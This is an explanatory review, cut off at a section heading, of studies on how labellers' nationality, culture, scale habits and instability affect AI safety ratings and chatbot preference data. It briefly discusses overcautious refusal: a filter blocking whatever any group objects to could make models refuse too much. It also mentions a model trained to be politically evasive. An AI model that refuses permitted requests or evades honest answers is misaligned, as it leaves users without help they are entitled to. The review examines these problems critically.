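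The divide between countries is smaller than it sounds, because two groups of five people will often disagree even if they come from the same place. Lee and colleagues measured this chance disagreement by repeatedly drawing two random groups of five from the 25 judgements on each post. The random groups agreed on about 81% of posts, and pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% on average, so nationality added only about two percentage points of disagreement.

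Some pairs of countries differed much more than others. Singapore and South Africa agreed on 74.0% of posts, while Australia and the United Kingdom agreed on 83.7%, more than the random groups did. Lee and colleagues recruited only Singaporeans through the platform Tictag, so part of Singapore's difference may come from who uses it.

Broad groupings can hide differences between countries. A later analysis by Saakyan and colleagues put Singapore and South Africa in the same cultural zone, although their raters agreed least. Zone alone did not significantly improve predictions for CREHate, but quadrants, which separate the two countries, did.

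One post in CREHate called the EFF, a South African political party, a terrorist organisation. Most of the South African raters labelled it hate, but most raters in each of the other four countries did not. If a developer gave each country one vote, the post would be labelled as not hate by four votes to one, and the raters most likely to know the party would be outvoted.

The labels don't show why the South Africans objected. They may have read the post as an attack on the EFF's voters, or some may have supported the party. It is also unclear whether the other raters saw nothing hateful in the post or had never heard of the EFF.

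Local raters are sometimes more lenient than foreign ones. The writer of a post from Singapore complained that Malays acted "holier than thou". Most raters in Australia, the United Kingdom and South Africa labelled the post hate, but most Singaporean raters did not. Malays are a minority in Singapore, so a group of five Singaporeans could easily include none.

Two of the researchers examined 400 of the posts that divided the countries and judged the likely reason for each disagreement. They attributed 31.7% of the cases to sarcasm and 27.3% to raters' personal bias on divisive topics. If they are right, much of the disagreement is about what a post means, and better context might resolve it. But the raters gave only labels, so these reasons are the researchers' interpretation.

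### Chatbot conversations in India and the United States

For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected ratings of 990 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into giving unsafe answers. The 173 raters, in India and the United States, judged the chatbot's last reply. Each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings, rather than the usual three to five. Raters answered 24 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and politics, and a single yes counted as a rating of unsafe. Some of the exchanges were mild. In one, quoted in *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models simulate people's answers, the chatbot's last reply told the user that they didn't have to talk to it.

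Saakyan and colleagues estimate that most Indian raters would call 223 of the 990 conversations unsafe, and most American raters 127. They classed 107 as unsafe for Indians only and 23 as unsafe for Americans only. Those 130 make up 13% of all the conversations, but more than a third of those that most raters in at least one country would call unsafe. There are at most 350 of these (223 plus 127), and fewer if the two groups' lists overlap.

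Aroyo and colleagues also had a set of 350 conversations rated only by Americans, and Google's in-house safety experts judged the same conversations. The experts disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of them, and in nearly all of these cases the experts thought the conversation unsafe and the majority did not. This gap is wider than the gap between any two countries in CREHate, although the tasks differ. The experts also write the guidelines for raters, so a company's standards could matter at least as much as its raters' nationality.

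### How a small average effect can decide particular texts

Chance is not a plausible explanation for the cultural differences in D3, which has about 139,000 usable ratings. But ratings vary much more between individuals than between countries or regions. In Davani and colleagues' model, which divides the variation differently from the later one, individual differences accounted for 39.5% of the variance, countries for 2.9% and regions for 0.7%.

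Saakyan and colleagues' results for D3 show the same pattern in points on the rating scale. The widest gap between two zones, the African-Islamic and the Confucian, was about half a point. Two people picked at random from the same zone would typically differ by about 0.7 points in general strictness. A rater's nationality is therefore a poor predictor of her ratings, and replacing her with someone from the same country could change the ratings more than moving the work to another country.

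Adding up many votes does not cancel out a cultural bias that the raters share. Suppose 55% of people in one country and 45% in another find a text offensive. A rater's country would account for only 1% of the variance in the votes. With five raters from each country, the majority view in each would depend largely on luck. With a thousand from each, the majority would almost certainly find the text offensive in the first country but not in the second.

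The average can also hide differences that run in opposite directions. The culture term β_C raises or lowers all of a zone's ratings by the same amount. If people in one zone objected more to insults against the church, and people in another objected more to insults against gay people, the differences could cancel out, leaving β_C close to zero and the disagreement in ε_ij, the part of the rating that the model does not explain. One post in CREHate congratulated Uganda on fighting "violent homosexuality". Of the raters from countries with secular and self-expression values, 11 of 15 called it hateful, compared with 1 of 5 from countries with secular and survival values. Two cultures can therefore differ widely over a text about religion or sexuality even when the average is 5%.

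Developers must still decide what to do with such texts. A filter that blocked everything any group objected to could block the complaint about the Catholic Church everywhere, even in countries where no rater minded it. Saakyan and colleagues warn that this policy could make models refuse too much or amount to censorship. They suggest adjusting a model to the place where people use it, which would require developers to know which places differ in their views.

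## Studies of which chatbot answers people in different countries prefer

Safety ratings record what people object to, but to train a chatbot, a developer also has to learn which of several acceptable answers people like best. Two large studies, one in 2023 and one in 2025, asked people in different countries which answers they preferred.

### How the two studies asked

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through the crowdworking site Prolific in November and December 2023. Each participant filled in a survey about their background and values and then held about six short conversations with chatbots. Participants chose their own topics. Two conversations could be about anything, two had to be about something that mattered to the participant, and two had to be about something people in their community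 would disagree on.

Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message. The participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100, and then continued the conversation with the highest-scoring model. This produced 8,011 conversations. The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes a good answer, so the scores should reflect personal taste more than most commercial labels do.

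Because participants chose their own topics, the conversations are realistic but hard to compare. For example, Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region did, and a person's score for an answer about abortion is weak evidence of how they would score a recipe.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead used a fixed set of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Who were the Normans?" and "Help me talk to my mom." Meta ran the study, and the polling firm YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 adults in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 randomly chosen prompts in a local language (Hindi or English in India) and picked the best of four answers to each.

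One of the four answers was the ordinary reply of Llama 3.3, a Meta model. The researchers selected the other three to express different values. For 70% of the prompts, these three lay along one of the two Inglehart-Welzel axes, with one near each end and a balanced one between them. On the first axis, a traditional answer scored 0, a balanced one 0.5 and a secular-rational one 1. The second axis worked the same way, from survival values at 0 to self-expression values at 1. A participant's position on an axis was the average score of the answers they picked. The main analysis excluded choices of the ordinary Llama reply because it usually leaned towards secular or self-expression values and would have skewed the averages.

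### Differences between countries

Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models by how often each beat the others, then repeated the ranking for separate groups of participants. Compared with the overall ranking, one of Meta's small Llama models fell seven places among participants from Asia, a small model from the French company Mistral rose seven places among those from Africa, and Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans.

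These shifts are weak evidence of cultural taste. They are the largest among many combinations of model and region, and the largest of many noisy numbers tend to be large partly by chance. When the researchers drew random groups of 100 people from the whole sample, the groups disagreed so much that the top ten models were fairly even. The American and British samples had at least 300 people each, which leaves at most 900 for the rest of the world, so the groups from Africa and Asia were probably not much larger than the random groups.

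Topics also affect the rankings. A small open model called Zephyr did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in those with no set topic, while Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. If people in one region raised more controversial subjects, a model like Zephyr could rank higher there even if people everywhere had the same taste.

Kirk and colleagues also tried to explain the scores from the form of the answers. Longer answers, numbered lists and a closing question raised scores. Line breaks and phrases like "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" lowered them, and refusals lowered them further. Together these features explained 6% of the variation in scores. The remaining 94% includes what the answers said, how each person used the slider, and any effect of culture, so the figure does not show how much nationality matters. Saakyan and colleagues' estimate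 for PRISM, that cultural zone explains about 1% of the differences between raters, is a more direct measure of that.

Fixed prompts allow a cleaner comparison. Zhang and colleagues report in an appendix that the distributions on the Inglehart-Welzel value axes looked much alike in all five countries, and that the axes did not account for variation between countries on these prompts. This is surprising, since Inglehart and Welzel derived the axes from differences between countries. The researchers suspect that their prompts were too ordinary. The original survey covered God, abortion, homosexuality and national pride, whereas their prompts were requests for productivity tips and wedding toasts. They compared the shapes of the distributions but did not calculate how much of the variation was between countries and how much was between individuals, so their result cannot be compared directly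 with the percentages from the safety studies.

The same appendix contains a large difference between countries that the main analysis leaves out. It reports how often people chose the ordinary Llama reply over the three value-laden ones:

| Country | Chose the ordinary Llama reply |
|---|---|
| United States | 61% |
| Italy | 53% |
| France | 51% |
| Brazil | 45% |
| India | 35% |

With about 60,000 choices in each country, chance cannot explain the 26-point gap between the United States and India, but the cause is unclear. The Llama model wrote its replies in English, so Americans read the originals, while most other participants read translations. Indians may have cared more about the values in the other answers, or may have disliked the style of the ordinary reply. Some may also have picked more carelessly, which would pull the figure towards the 25% expected from random picking.

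### Differences within countries

People's scores on the two axes varied widely within each country. Most people scored near the middle, but every country had a substantial number in each of the four quadrants, including the traditional and survival-oriented one. If this is right, a developer who hires five Brazilians can't assume that their views represent those of Brazilians in general. Nationality was also a poor guide to any one person's safety ratings.

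The spread of scores is uncertain because each person's score rests on very few choices. Each participant saw 20 prompts, of which about 14 concerned the Inglehart-Welzel axes, or seven per axis if they were evenly split. Americans chose the ordinary Llama reply 61% of the time, and those choices did not count towards the score, which leaves the average American with about three choices per axis. With so few, someone who picked at random among the three value-laden answers would often score 0.2 or 0.8. Part of the spread must therefore be due to chance, and a survey with more prompts per person would show how much.

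Other evidence points to real disagreement within countries. In PRISM, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked the chatbots some version of "Does God exist?" Kirk and colleagues found that preferences still differed among people in groups like this one, who had all asked the same thing. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) cite a 2024 poll of young Malaysians on whether the country should keep special privileges for Malays and other indigenous groups, known as Bumiputera. Overall, 49% supported the privileges and 48% favoured equal treatment. But 73% of young Malays supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents from the eastern states of Sabah and Sarawak favoured equal treatment. On this question, whether a developer hired Malay labellers or labellers from Sabah could matter more than whether it hired in Malaysia at all.

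### Who chooses the model, and who has to use it

Kirk and colleagues used PRISM's nationally representative samples to simulate a few people choosing a model for everyone. They drew a random group from the American sample, found the model that group rated highest on average, and checked how much other Americans liked it. They repeated this many times with groups of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people, and with groups of 100 who were all men, all white or all aged 45 and over. They did the same with the British sample.

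Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. Groups drawn from one part of the population also tended to make worse choices for the people they left out. In the American sample, for example, groups of men made worse choices for the country as a whole than mixed groups of the same size.

Compared with the choices of representative groups, those made by groups of 100 white Americans suited the population as a whole slightly better but suited non-white Americans less well. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would miss this difference and judge the all-white groups to be the better panels.

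No single model pleased most people. An American shown the most popular model's answer beside answers from three other models picked at random had a 45% chance of choosing the popular model's.

The simulation stayed within single countries, so it doesn't measure how well models chosen by Americans would suit Kenyans. It also involved choosing among finished models rather than training new ones, although other researchers have since trained models on parts of PRISM. The same reasoning should apply to nationality wherever tastes differ between countries as they do between these groups, but PRISM's regional samples are too small to show how large the loss would be.

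### Answers that labellers never see

Labellers can only choose among the answers they are shown. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model produces four secular replies, a religious labeller has to pick one of them, and the developer learns which secular wording she minds least. Hiring more religious labellers would not help, because they would be choosing from the same four replies.

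To find out how often this happens, the researchers had 21 models, from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, answer the survey's prompts. GPT-4o then classified each answer as more traditional or more secular than the balanced answer that participants had seen, and as more oriented towards survival or self-expression. Its classifications matched the researchers' hand labels 80% to 91% of the time. In English, nearly all the models fell in the secular and self-expression quadrant. They mostly stayed there in French, Italian and Portuguese, but in Hindi some gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers. The newest Anthropic model tested dates from February 2025, so current models may behave differently.

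The paper's best-known figure, that the models' English answers matched only 41% of human preferences, comes from this comparison. The researchers took the models' lowest score on each axis and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The other 59% had picked answers that were, on average, more traditional or more survival-oriented than those of any model.

The result does not show that 59% of people dislike what chatbots write, because the calculation excludes every occasion on which a participant chose the ordinary Llama reply. In the United States, that was most of them. People with no consistent values might also have produced nearly the same result. The models' lowest scores were probably close to 0.5, and if a person picks at random and three choices count on each axis, the probability of scoring at least 0.5 on both axes is about 40%.

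The evidence that some kinds of answer are missing is independent of that figure. Developers usually create a set of answers by asking a model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words (temperature sampling). The researchers checked sets of four such answers and found that, averaged across the models, 15% contained at least one traditional answer and 30% contained at least one survival-oriented answer.

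Showing labellers more answers of the same sort would be an inefficient remedy. If each answer has an independent probability p of being traditional, the probability of at least one among four is

1 − (1 − p)⁴

If this equals 15%, p is about 4%. At that rate, a labeller would need to see about 23 answers to have a 60% chance of seeing a traditional one. The number needed is probably higher, because on some prompts a model may almost never give a traditional answer.

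As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which the model writes all four answers together and becomes less likely to repeat a kind of answer it has already written. They did this by telling the model to produce four responses "that represent diverse values", without naming any values. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer from 30% to 53%.

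The researchers then tested whether a model could learn a preference from each kind of set. GPT-4o simulated a labeller who always preferred, for example, the more traditional answer, and labelled answers to prompts that people had written for PRISM. The researchers trained a small Llama model on these labels with direct preference optimisation and compared it with the original. The table shows how often the trained model's answers fitted the target value better than the original's, so 50% means that training did not move the model towards that value.

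| Target value | Four answers from one model | PRISM's answers from 21 models | Negatively correlated answers from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Although this imaginary labeller was perfectly consistent and had no one to fear, the model learned little about her preferences from the ordinary sets of answers. Answers from 21 models were not much better, because the models tended to agree. The new method did not succeed in every test. When the researchers showed the small model ten sample answers instead of training it, its answers became less survival-oriented. The experiment shows that a model can learn a preference from such a set, but because GPT-4o both did the labelling and graded the results, it does not show whether real people with traditional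 values would like the trained model.

Meta used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid labellers. The labellers lived in the same five countries as the YouGov survey's respondents but were a separate group. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

The set of answers shown to labellers also affects whether their labels can reveal political pressure. Suppose a model has already learned to be evasive about a president, and all four of its answers avoid the question. Labellers who are afraid to choose a frank answer would have the same evasive options as those who aren't, and nobody could tell their labels apart. Developers have to include a frank answer to learn anything from honest labellers on such a topic.

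### When people accept several answers

A comparison forces labellers to pick a winner even if they think several answers are good. Chua and colleagues removed this requirement in a small study in Malaysia. They collected recurring topics from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts and turned them into prompts about religion, language, work and government. Three models answered every prompt, and three people separately marked each answer as acceptable or unacceptable and explained why. The final data cover 20 participants and 107 prompts.

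On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more of the three people. For example, on a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three accepted an answer that gave practical advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations. Training that rewards only the most popular answer would treat the other acceptable answers as failures. Chua and colleagues call the loss of such answers "preference-validity compression". They illustrate it with the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined it to form Malaysia.

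Participants in the study marked 625 of the 963 answers they judged as acceptable, or 65%. If each of them had accepted answers at random at that rate, regardless of content, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support, which is close to the reported 79%. The result therefore shows that people found most of the answers acceptable. It doesn't show that Malaysia's different communities supported different answers, and the study could hardly have tested that with three randomly assigned people per prompt.

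The paper also reports that picking a single winner for each prompt was misleading, because one model's answers won on 57 prompts although another model's answers were accepted more times in total. But two or more answers tied for first place on 44 prompts, so the tie-breaking rule may have created much of the first model's lead.

The study's yes-or-no format is still useful for studying bias because it shows whether labellers would accept an answer they don't prefer, which ordinary preference labels don't show. When labellers in two countries prefer different answers, a developer can satisfy both groups with one model if they would accept either answer, but not if each group rejects the other's favourite.

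### Which kinds of government the studies cover

V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, sorts countries into four types of regime. In a closed autocracy, such as China, Vietnam or Saudi Arabia, citizens cannot choose between parties in an election for the national government. An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections, but they are not free and fair, or citizens lack the freedoms that would make them so. The other two types are electoral democracies and liberal democracies. In liberal democracies, the courts and the legislature also limit the government's power.

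None of the five countries in the Meta study is a closed autocracy. V-Dem classifies the United States, France, Italy and Brazil as democracies. It reclassified India as an electoral autocracy in its 2021 report and kept it in that group in its 2025 report. Malaysia holds multiparty elections, so it is not a closed autocracy either.

Indians chose the ordinary Llama reply least often, but a result from India alone cannot establish how autocracy affects preferences, because India also differs from the other four countries in language, income and religion. The five countries were similar on the value axes, but this does not suggest that Indians felt free to speak, since choosing between two answers about the Normans does not require courage.

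PRISM's total of 75 countries is based on where participants were born. A woman born and raised in Shanghai who now lives in London would add China to the total, though she may face little risk from the Chinese authorities. All the participants also spoke English and worked through an international website, which is unusual in most closed autocracies.

Commercial labellers in China, a closed autocracy, have already helped label Nvidia's public training dataset HelpSteer3-Preference. But the studies that compare preferences between countries provide little or no evidence about people in closed autocracies.

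Political topics are also scarce, or depend on participants' willingness to raise them. Meta's researchers used a model to write the standard prompts for Community Alignment and told it to avoid politics, misinformation and human rights. Labellers also wrote their own prompts, and the instructions suggested politics as one possible subject. PRISM invited participants to discuss controversial topics, and they discussed abortion and the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. But the researchers told them in the consent form that the data would be published without their names. Participants who worried about publication could choose a harmless controversy, and the data would not show which topics they had avoided.

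The Malaysian study had a similar gap. Participants could skip any prompt that made them uncomfortable, and the researchers dropped every prompt that did not have all three judgements. They began with 371 prompts and kept 107. They also removed some because the scenarios made no sense, and they report only the total, so it is unclear how many of the missing prompts participants had skipped.

Community Alignment contains one small sign of political caution. Its labellers could decline to state their political orientation, and 8% did so in the United States, 11% in India, 12% in Brazil, about 12% in France and 18% in Italy. If fear of the state were the main reason, India should have had the highest share. Local habits of privacy seem a likelier explanation, although a nervous person could also have avoided answering by choosing another option, "I don't think of myself in this way", which 27%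 of the Indian labellers chose.

Both large projects also made honesty easier than ordinary labelling work does. Meta told labellers to give only their own opinion, to ignore what the company might want and to leave out anything that could identify them. Neither project compared these conditions with conditions that protected labellers less, so even with thousands of participants in China or Vietnam, neither could have shown whether people there privately preferred answers other than the ones they chose.

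## Other explanations for differences between countries' ratings

Two countries' average ratings can differ even when people in both hold the same values. Raters may use the scale differently, read different translations or have no settled opinion. A developer who mistakes this gap for a difference in values might adapt a model to preferences that people don't have.

### Habits in using a scale

A response style is a habit of using a rating scale in a certain way, whatever the question. Some people tend to agree, some choose the ends of the scale, and some stay in the middle. In *Rating versus ranking*, Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues (2009) compared these habits in 16 countries, including Brazil, India, Sweden and Taiwan. They asked 1,965 undergraduates how important various features of a job were, using a five-point scale. A few years later they asked 1,714 MBA students similar questions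 on a seven-point scale. The results below are for questionnaires in each country's own language.

| Type of answer | Five-point scale | Seven-point scale | Change in country differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 21.2% | 13.2% | −69% |
| Either end | 28.2% | 23.2% | −43% |
| Above the middle | 67.9% | 71.5% | −28% |
| Below the middle | 10.3% | 14.6% | −34% |

The last column refers to a statistic that compares the variation between countries with the variation within them. For answers at either end of the scale, Harzing and colleagues report a fall of 57%, but the statistics they list give 43%. Countries differed significantly in all four habits on both scales, but less on the longer one. The longer scale may not explain the whole reduction, because the students and some of the questions also changed. Some of the differences between countries may also be real, since people in one country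 may care more about pay, security and friendly colleagues than people in another.

Earlier research cited by Harzing and colleagues found more extreme answers in Latin America and more middle answers in East Asia. In D3, the 21-country dataset, Chinese raters' average offensiveness score was below 0.6 on a scale whose middle was 2. A habit of choosing the middle would have raised that average, so it can't explain why they found the comments so inoffensive. Extreme answers could have raised or lowered the Latin American average, depending on which end people favoured.

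### When the same view gets different scores

A question has measurement invariance if people who hold the same view give the same answer, whatever group they belong to. For example, suppose people in two countries find a joke mildly offensive and a slur very offensive, with strengths v of 4 and 8 on a private scale from 0 to 10. They turn these feelings into ratings by the rule

rating = a + b · v

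In both countries b is 0.5, but a is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The first country's raters give the joke a 2 and the slur a 4, and the second country's give them a 3 and a 5. The countries' average ratings differ by one point although their raters' views are identical. A developer who blocks everything rated 3 or higher would block the joke if they used the second country's ratings, but not if they used the first's.

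Comparing averages requires a and b to be the same in both countries, a condition called scalar invariance. If only b is the same, the developer can still compare the distance between the joke and the slur, which is 2 points in each country.

Surveys of values have this problem too. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) cites research in which a World Values Survey measure of support for liberal democracy failed the usual tests of scalar invariance across 60 countries. It recommends treating its own country scores on social liberalism as a ranking rather than as exact measurements. Saakyan and colleagues' quadrants use axes from the World Values Survey, so if those axes are equally imprecise, some countries near zero may be in the wrong quadrant.

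Researchers can partly correct for scale habits afterwards. *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026) describes subtracting each listener's average from each of their 36 ratings and dividing the result by the spread of those ratings. In the example above, this gives the joke −1 and the slur +1 in both countries. But the correction also erases a true difference if people in one country find everything more offensive. Harzing and colleagues therefore preferred to avoid the problem when collecting answers.

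### What pairwise choices fix

If the developer asks which text is worse, raters in both countries choose the slur, and the value of a no longer matters. Harzing and colleagues used a similar method with the MBA students, who read short descriptions of management problems and picked the best three of seven solutions. Because ranking doesn't use a rating scale, respondents can't agree too readily or choose extreme ratings.

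The country groups based on the rankings also matched earlier research on culture more closely. Canada, for example, most resembled Portugal in the job ratings, but Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States in the rankings. However, the rankings and ratings covered different subjects, so the change of format may not be the only reason for the difference.

An answer's position can bias pairwise choices. In a classic experiment, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. A developer can cancel out this bias by showing the answers in random order. *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles* compares two other question formats and finds distinctive response styles in each, so changing the format does not guarantee that such biases disappear.

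Labellers asked to choose the better answer may also interpret "better" differently. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that one labeller may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. If the usual interpretation differs between countries, labellers' choices will differ too, even if people want the same things from a chatbot. Clearer labelling guidelines could remove that difference, but not one caused by a real disagreement about values.

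### Translation, location and experience

Translating a rating scale can change its meaning. Harzing and colleagues cite a study in which English speakers gave "good" a strength of 74 and "very good" 87, while Japanese speakers gave the equivalent words 91 and 101. The Japanese word for "good" was rated stronger than the English "very good". Asking people to choose between two answers avoids this problem, but they may still read the answers in different translations, as they did in Meta's study.

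Using English in every country can hide differences between them. In an earlier study by Harzing and colleagues, students' answers differed less between countries when they answered in English than when they used their own language. People may adapt to the culture they associate with English, or avoid firm answers in a language they know less well. D3 and PRISM both relied on English, so they may understate some differences between countries.

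Some labellers may misreport where they live, for example because a platform offers more work in certain countries. There seems to be no published estimate of how common this is. If misreporting mixes two countries' labellers, it usually makes the countries' ratings look more alike. Suppose 70% of people in one country and 40% in another prefer an answer, but a fifth of the labellers who say they live in the first country really live in the second. The first country's figure falls to 64%, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 24.

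Experience with chatbots may also affect ratings. Someone new to them might be impressed by a fluent but empty answer that a regular user would recognise as padding. If regular users are more common in one country, the resulting difference in ratings could look cultural. No study seems to have tested this among labellers. The closest evidence comes from *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2017), which reports that students who had learned more about differences between countries gave more extreme answers to questions about behaviour, but not to questions about performance. Greater confidence may explain the more extreme answers.

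### Labels without a settled preference

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many labels do not reflect a settled preference. To test this, they looked for people who had judged the same or nearly the same thing more than once. In PRISM, one participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. The researchers found 44 cases in which a person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of these cases and had formed one on the spot in 14.

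It is less clear how common such changes are. The paper's main text gives 19.9% as the share of comparable pairs in PRISM that are inconsistent, while an appendix gives 54.9% at the same similarity cutoff. The larger figure may include different answers to the same prompt, which a person could reasonably score differently.

The researchers also used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. When two prompts made the same request in different words, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

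Next, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater:

inconsistency = (variance of her ratings within a theme) / (variance expected in a random set of her ratings)

A theme might be privacy or self-harm. A ratio well below 1 means that a rater gives similar ratings to prompts on the same theme, and a ratio near 1 means that theme makes little difference to how much her ratings vary. The ratio is an imperfect test of consistency because prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, and a careful rater who notices the differences may look inconsistent.

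The paper's two best-known results depend on this ratio. According to the abstract, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. In a simulation described in the appendix, five-person panels drawn only from the more consistent half of raters reached a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 prompts, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half did so on 11. The appendix doesn't show how these counts lead to 18.6%.

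Ghafouri and colleagues also say in their abstract that filtering moved average ratings by more than 13 points. In their analysis, however, 13.19 points is the gap between two groups, with the more consistent half rating prompts as more harmful than the less consistent half did. If both halves supplied equally many ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The comparison does suggest that inconsistency is more than random noise, because the less consistent raters were also more lenient. The study did not test whether filtering improves a reward model.

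### Choice blindness

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people notice when someone swaps their choice. Fifty participants compared pairs of chatbot answers and then justified each choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to object in 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant chose an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, then defended the swapped answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet, as "specific and accurate".

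Wu's experiment did not compare countries. It measured whether people noticed the swap, not whether they would have made the same choice again. Someone may sincerely prefer an answer and still fail to recognise it a minute later, or may notice the swap and not bother to complain. 40% of the participants showed some awareness of the swap. The result does cast doubt on written justifications as a way to check labels, because people can give a convincing reason for a choice they did not make.

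### Temporary states

Working conditions could also affect a whole team's judgement for a time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that labellers under lasting strain may come to favour answers that comfort and validate the user immediately. They represent the effect as

p̄ = p₀ + f · δ

Here p₀ is the usual probability of choosing the comforting answer, f is the share of labels from people in the altered state, and δ is how much that state changes the probability. If a fifth of the labels come from people under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, an even split becomes 53% to 47% in its favour.

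If a company sends distressing work mainly to one country, the effect of that work on labellers could look like a national difference. But Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk collected no data from labellers, and their numbers are only illustrations. They propose an audit and make five predictions, including that the preference for validating answers grows with the time someone has spent on distressing material. Testing that prediction would require records that only companies hold. The direct evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation, not from comparing chatbot answers.

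### Why random changes cannot explain a lasting gap

Jenke and King (2026) report in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* that about 25% of survey respondents answer differently when asked the same question twice, and that this has been true for at least 75 years. The figure is relevant to pairwise labels because it refers to questions with two options, as conference slides on the same work specify (King and Jenke, 2026). A summary of one of King's talks, *Is survey instability due to respondents who don't understand politics*, attributes most of the changes to ordinary human error, such as a wandering mind, in people whose preferences are stable. Jenke and King do not blame missing preferences or badly written questions.

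If each person has a stable preference but picks the wrong option with probability e, their two answers to the same question will differ with probability 2e(1 − e), which is 25% when e is about 15%. If 60% of people in one country and 40% in another prefer answer A, these errors would change the observed figures to about 57% and 43%. Random errors therefore make the difference between the countries look smaller than it is.

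Random errors can make ratings differ between two countries with the same preferences only if people in one country make more errors. Suppose 80% prefer A in both countries, but the error rate is 5% in one and 25% in the other. A would then win 77% of choices in the first and 65% in the second, which is still a majority in both. Random errors could produce opposite majorities only if more than half the answers in one country were wrong.

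PluriHarms shows how changes in individual raters' scores can cancel out in the average. On one pair of equivalent prompts about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3. The reactor prompts, by contrast, averaged 79.6 and 64.7, so the change in wording must have shifted many people's scores in the same direction.

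Cultural zone improved predictions in six of Saakyan and colleagues' eight datasets, which covered different texts and raters, so random instability is a poor explanation. Scale habits, translations and working conditions remain possible explanations, because they too can affect many texts in the same way. They are weaker explanations for why the gap between women's and men's ratings in D3 reversed between English-speaking countries and the Confucian zone. A habit shared by everyone in a zone would shift women's and men's ratings in the same direction.

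### Designs that separate the explanations

Different designs test for different problems:

| Possible cause | Do pairwise choices remove it? | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Scale habits | Yes | Anchoring vignettes |
| Different meanings of "helpful" | No | Interviews about how labellers apply the word |
| Translation | Only for the scale's wording | Random assignment of bilingual labellers to a language |
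| Misreported location | No | Independent checks of residence |
| Experience with chatbots | No | Comparison of equally experienced users |
| Unstable preferences | No | Repeated items |
| Temporary states | No | The same labellers under different conditions |

The cheapest test is to show labellers some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each labeller's items, with at least 20 other items between the two showings, which adds $250 to a $5,000 project in their example. If countries' ratings still differ among labellers who answer consistently, unstable preferences are unlikely to be the cause. The test cannot show whether labellers understand "helpful" differently, because a labeller can apply her own meaning consistently.

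Labellers from every country should judge some of the same texts, to help researchers tell whether ratings differ because of the labellers or because of their tasks. The raters in CulturalFrames did not do this. Some labellers should also work in more than one team or language. If a bilingual labeller's choices change when she moves from the English team to the Hindi one, her nationality cannot be the reason.

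*Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) introduced anchoring vignettes for questions that people in different countries may interpret differently. Respondents rate themselves and several imaginary people on the same scale. In a survey about political influence, for example, one vignette describes a woman without clean drinking water whose neighbours support an opposition candidate who is likely to win. Researchers then compare each respondent's self-rating with that respondent's ratings of the imaginary people.

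For labelling, the anchors could be a few fixed texts of increasing offensiveness. If raters in one country give both the joke and the mildest anchor a 2, and raters in the other give both a 3, the two groups find the joke equally offensive. This works only if people in the two countries see the anchors the same way. An insult to a religion would be a poor anchor, and so would criticism of a government that some raters are afraid to judge.

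## Surveys of political honesty under surveillance, war and unrest

Pollsters in authoritarian countries and companies that collect labels on political topics both worry that people may give the safe answer instead of the true one. Political scientists call the resulting error sensitivity bias, the gap between what people report on a delicate question and what is true of them. They have tried to measure it in China, Russia and many other countries. Their respondents answered survey questions rather than rating chatbot answers, so the findings apply to labellers only by analogy, but they give some idea of how large the problem could be.

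### How a list experiment works

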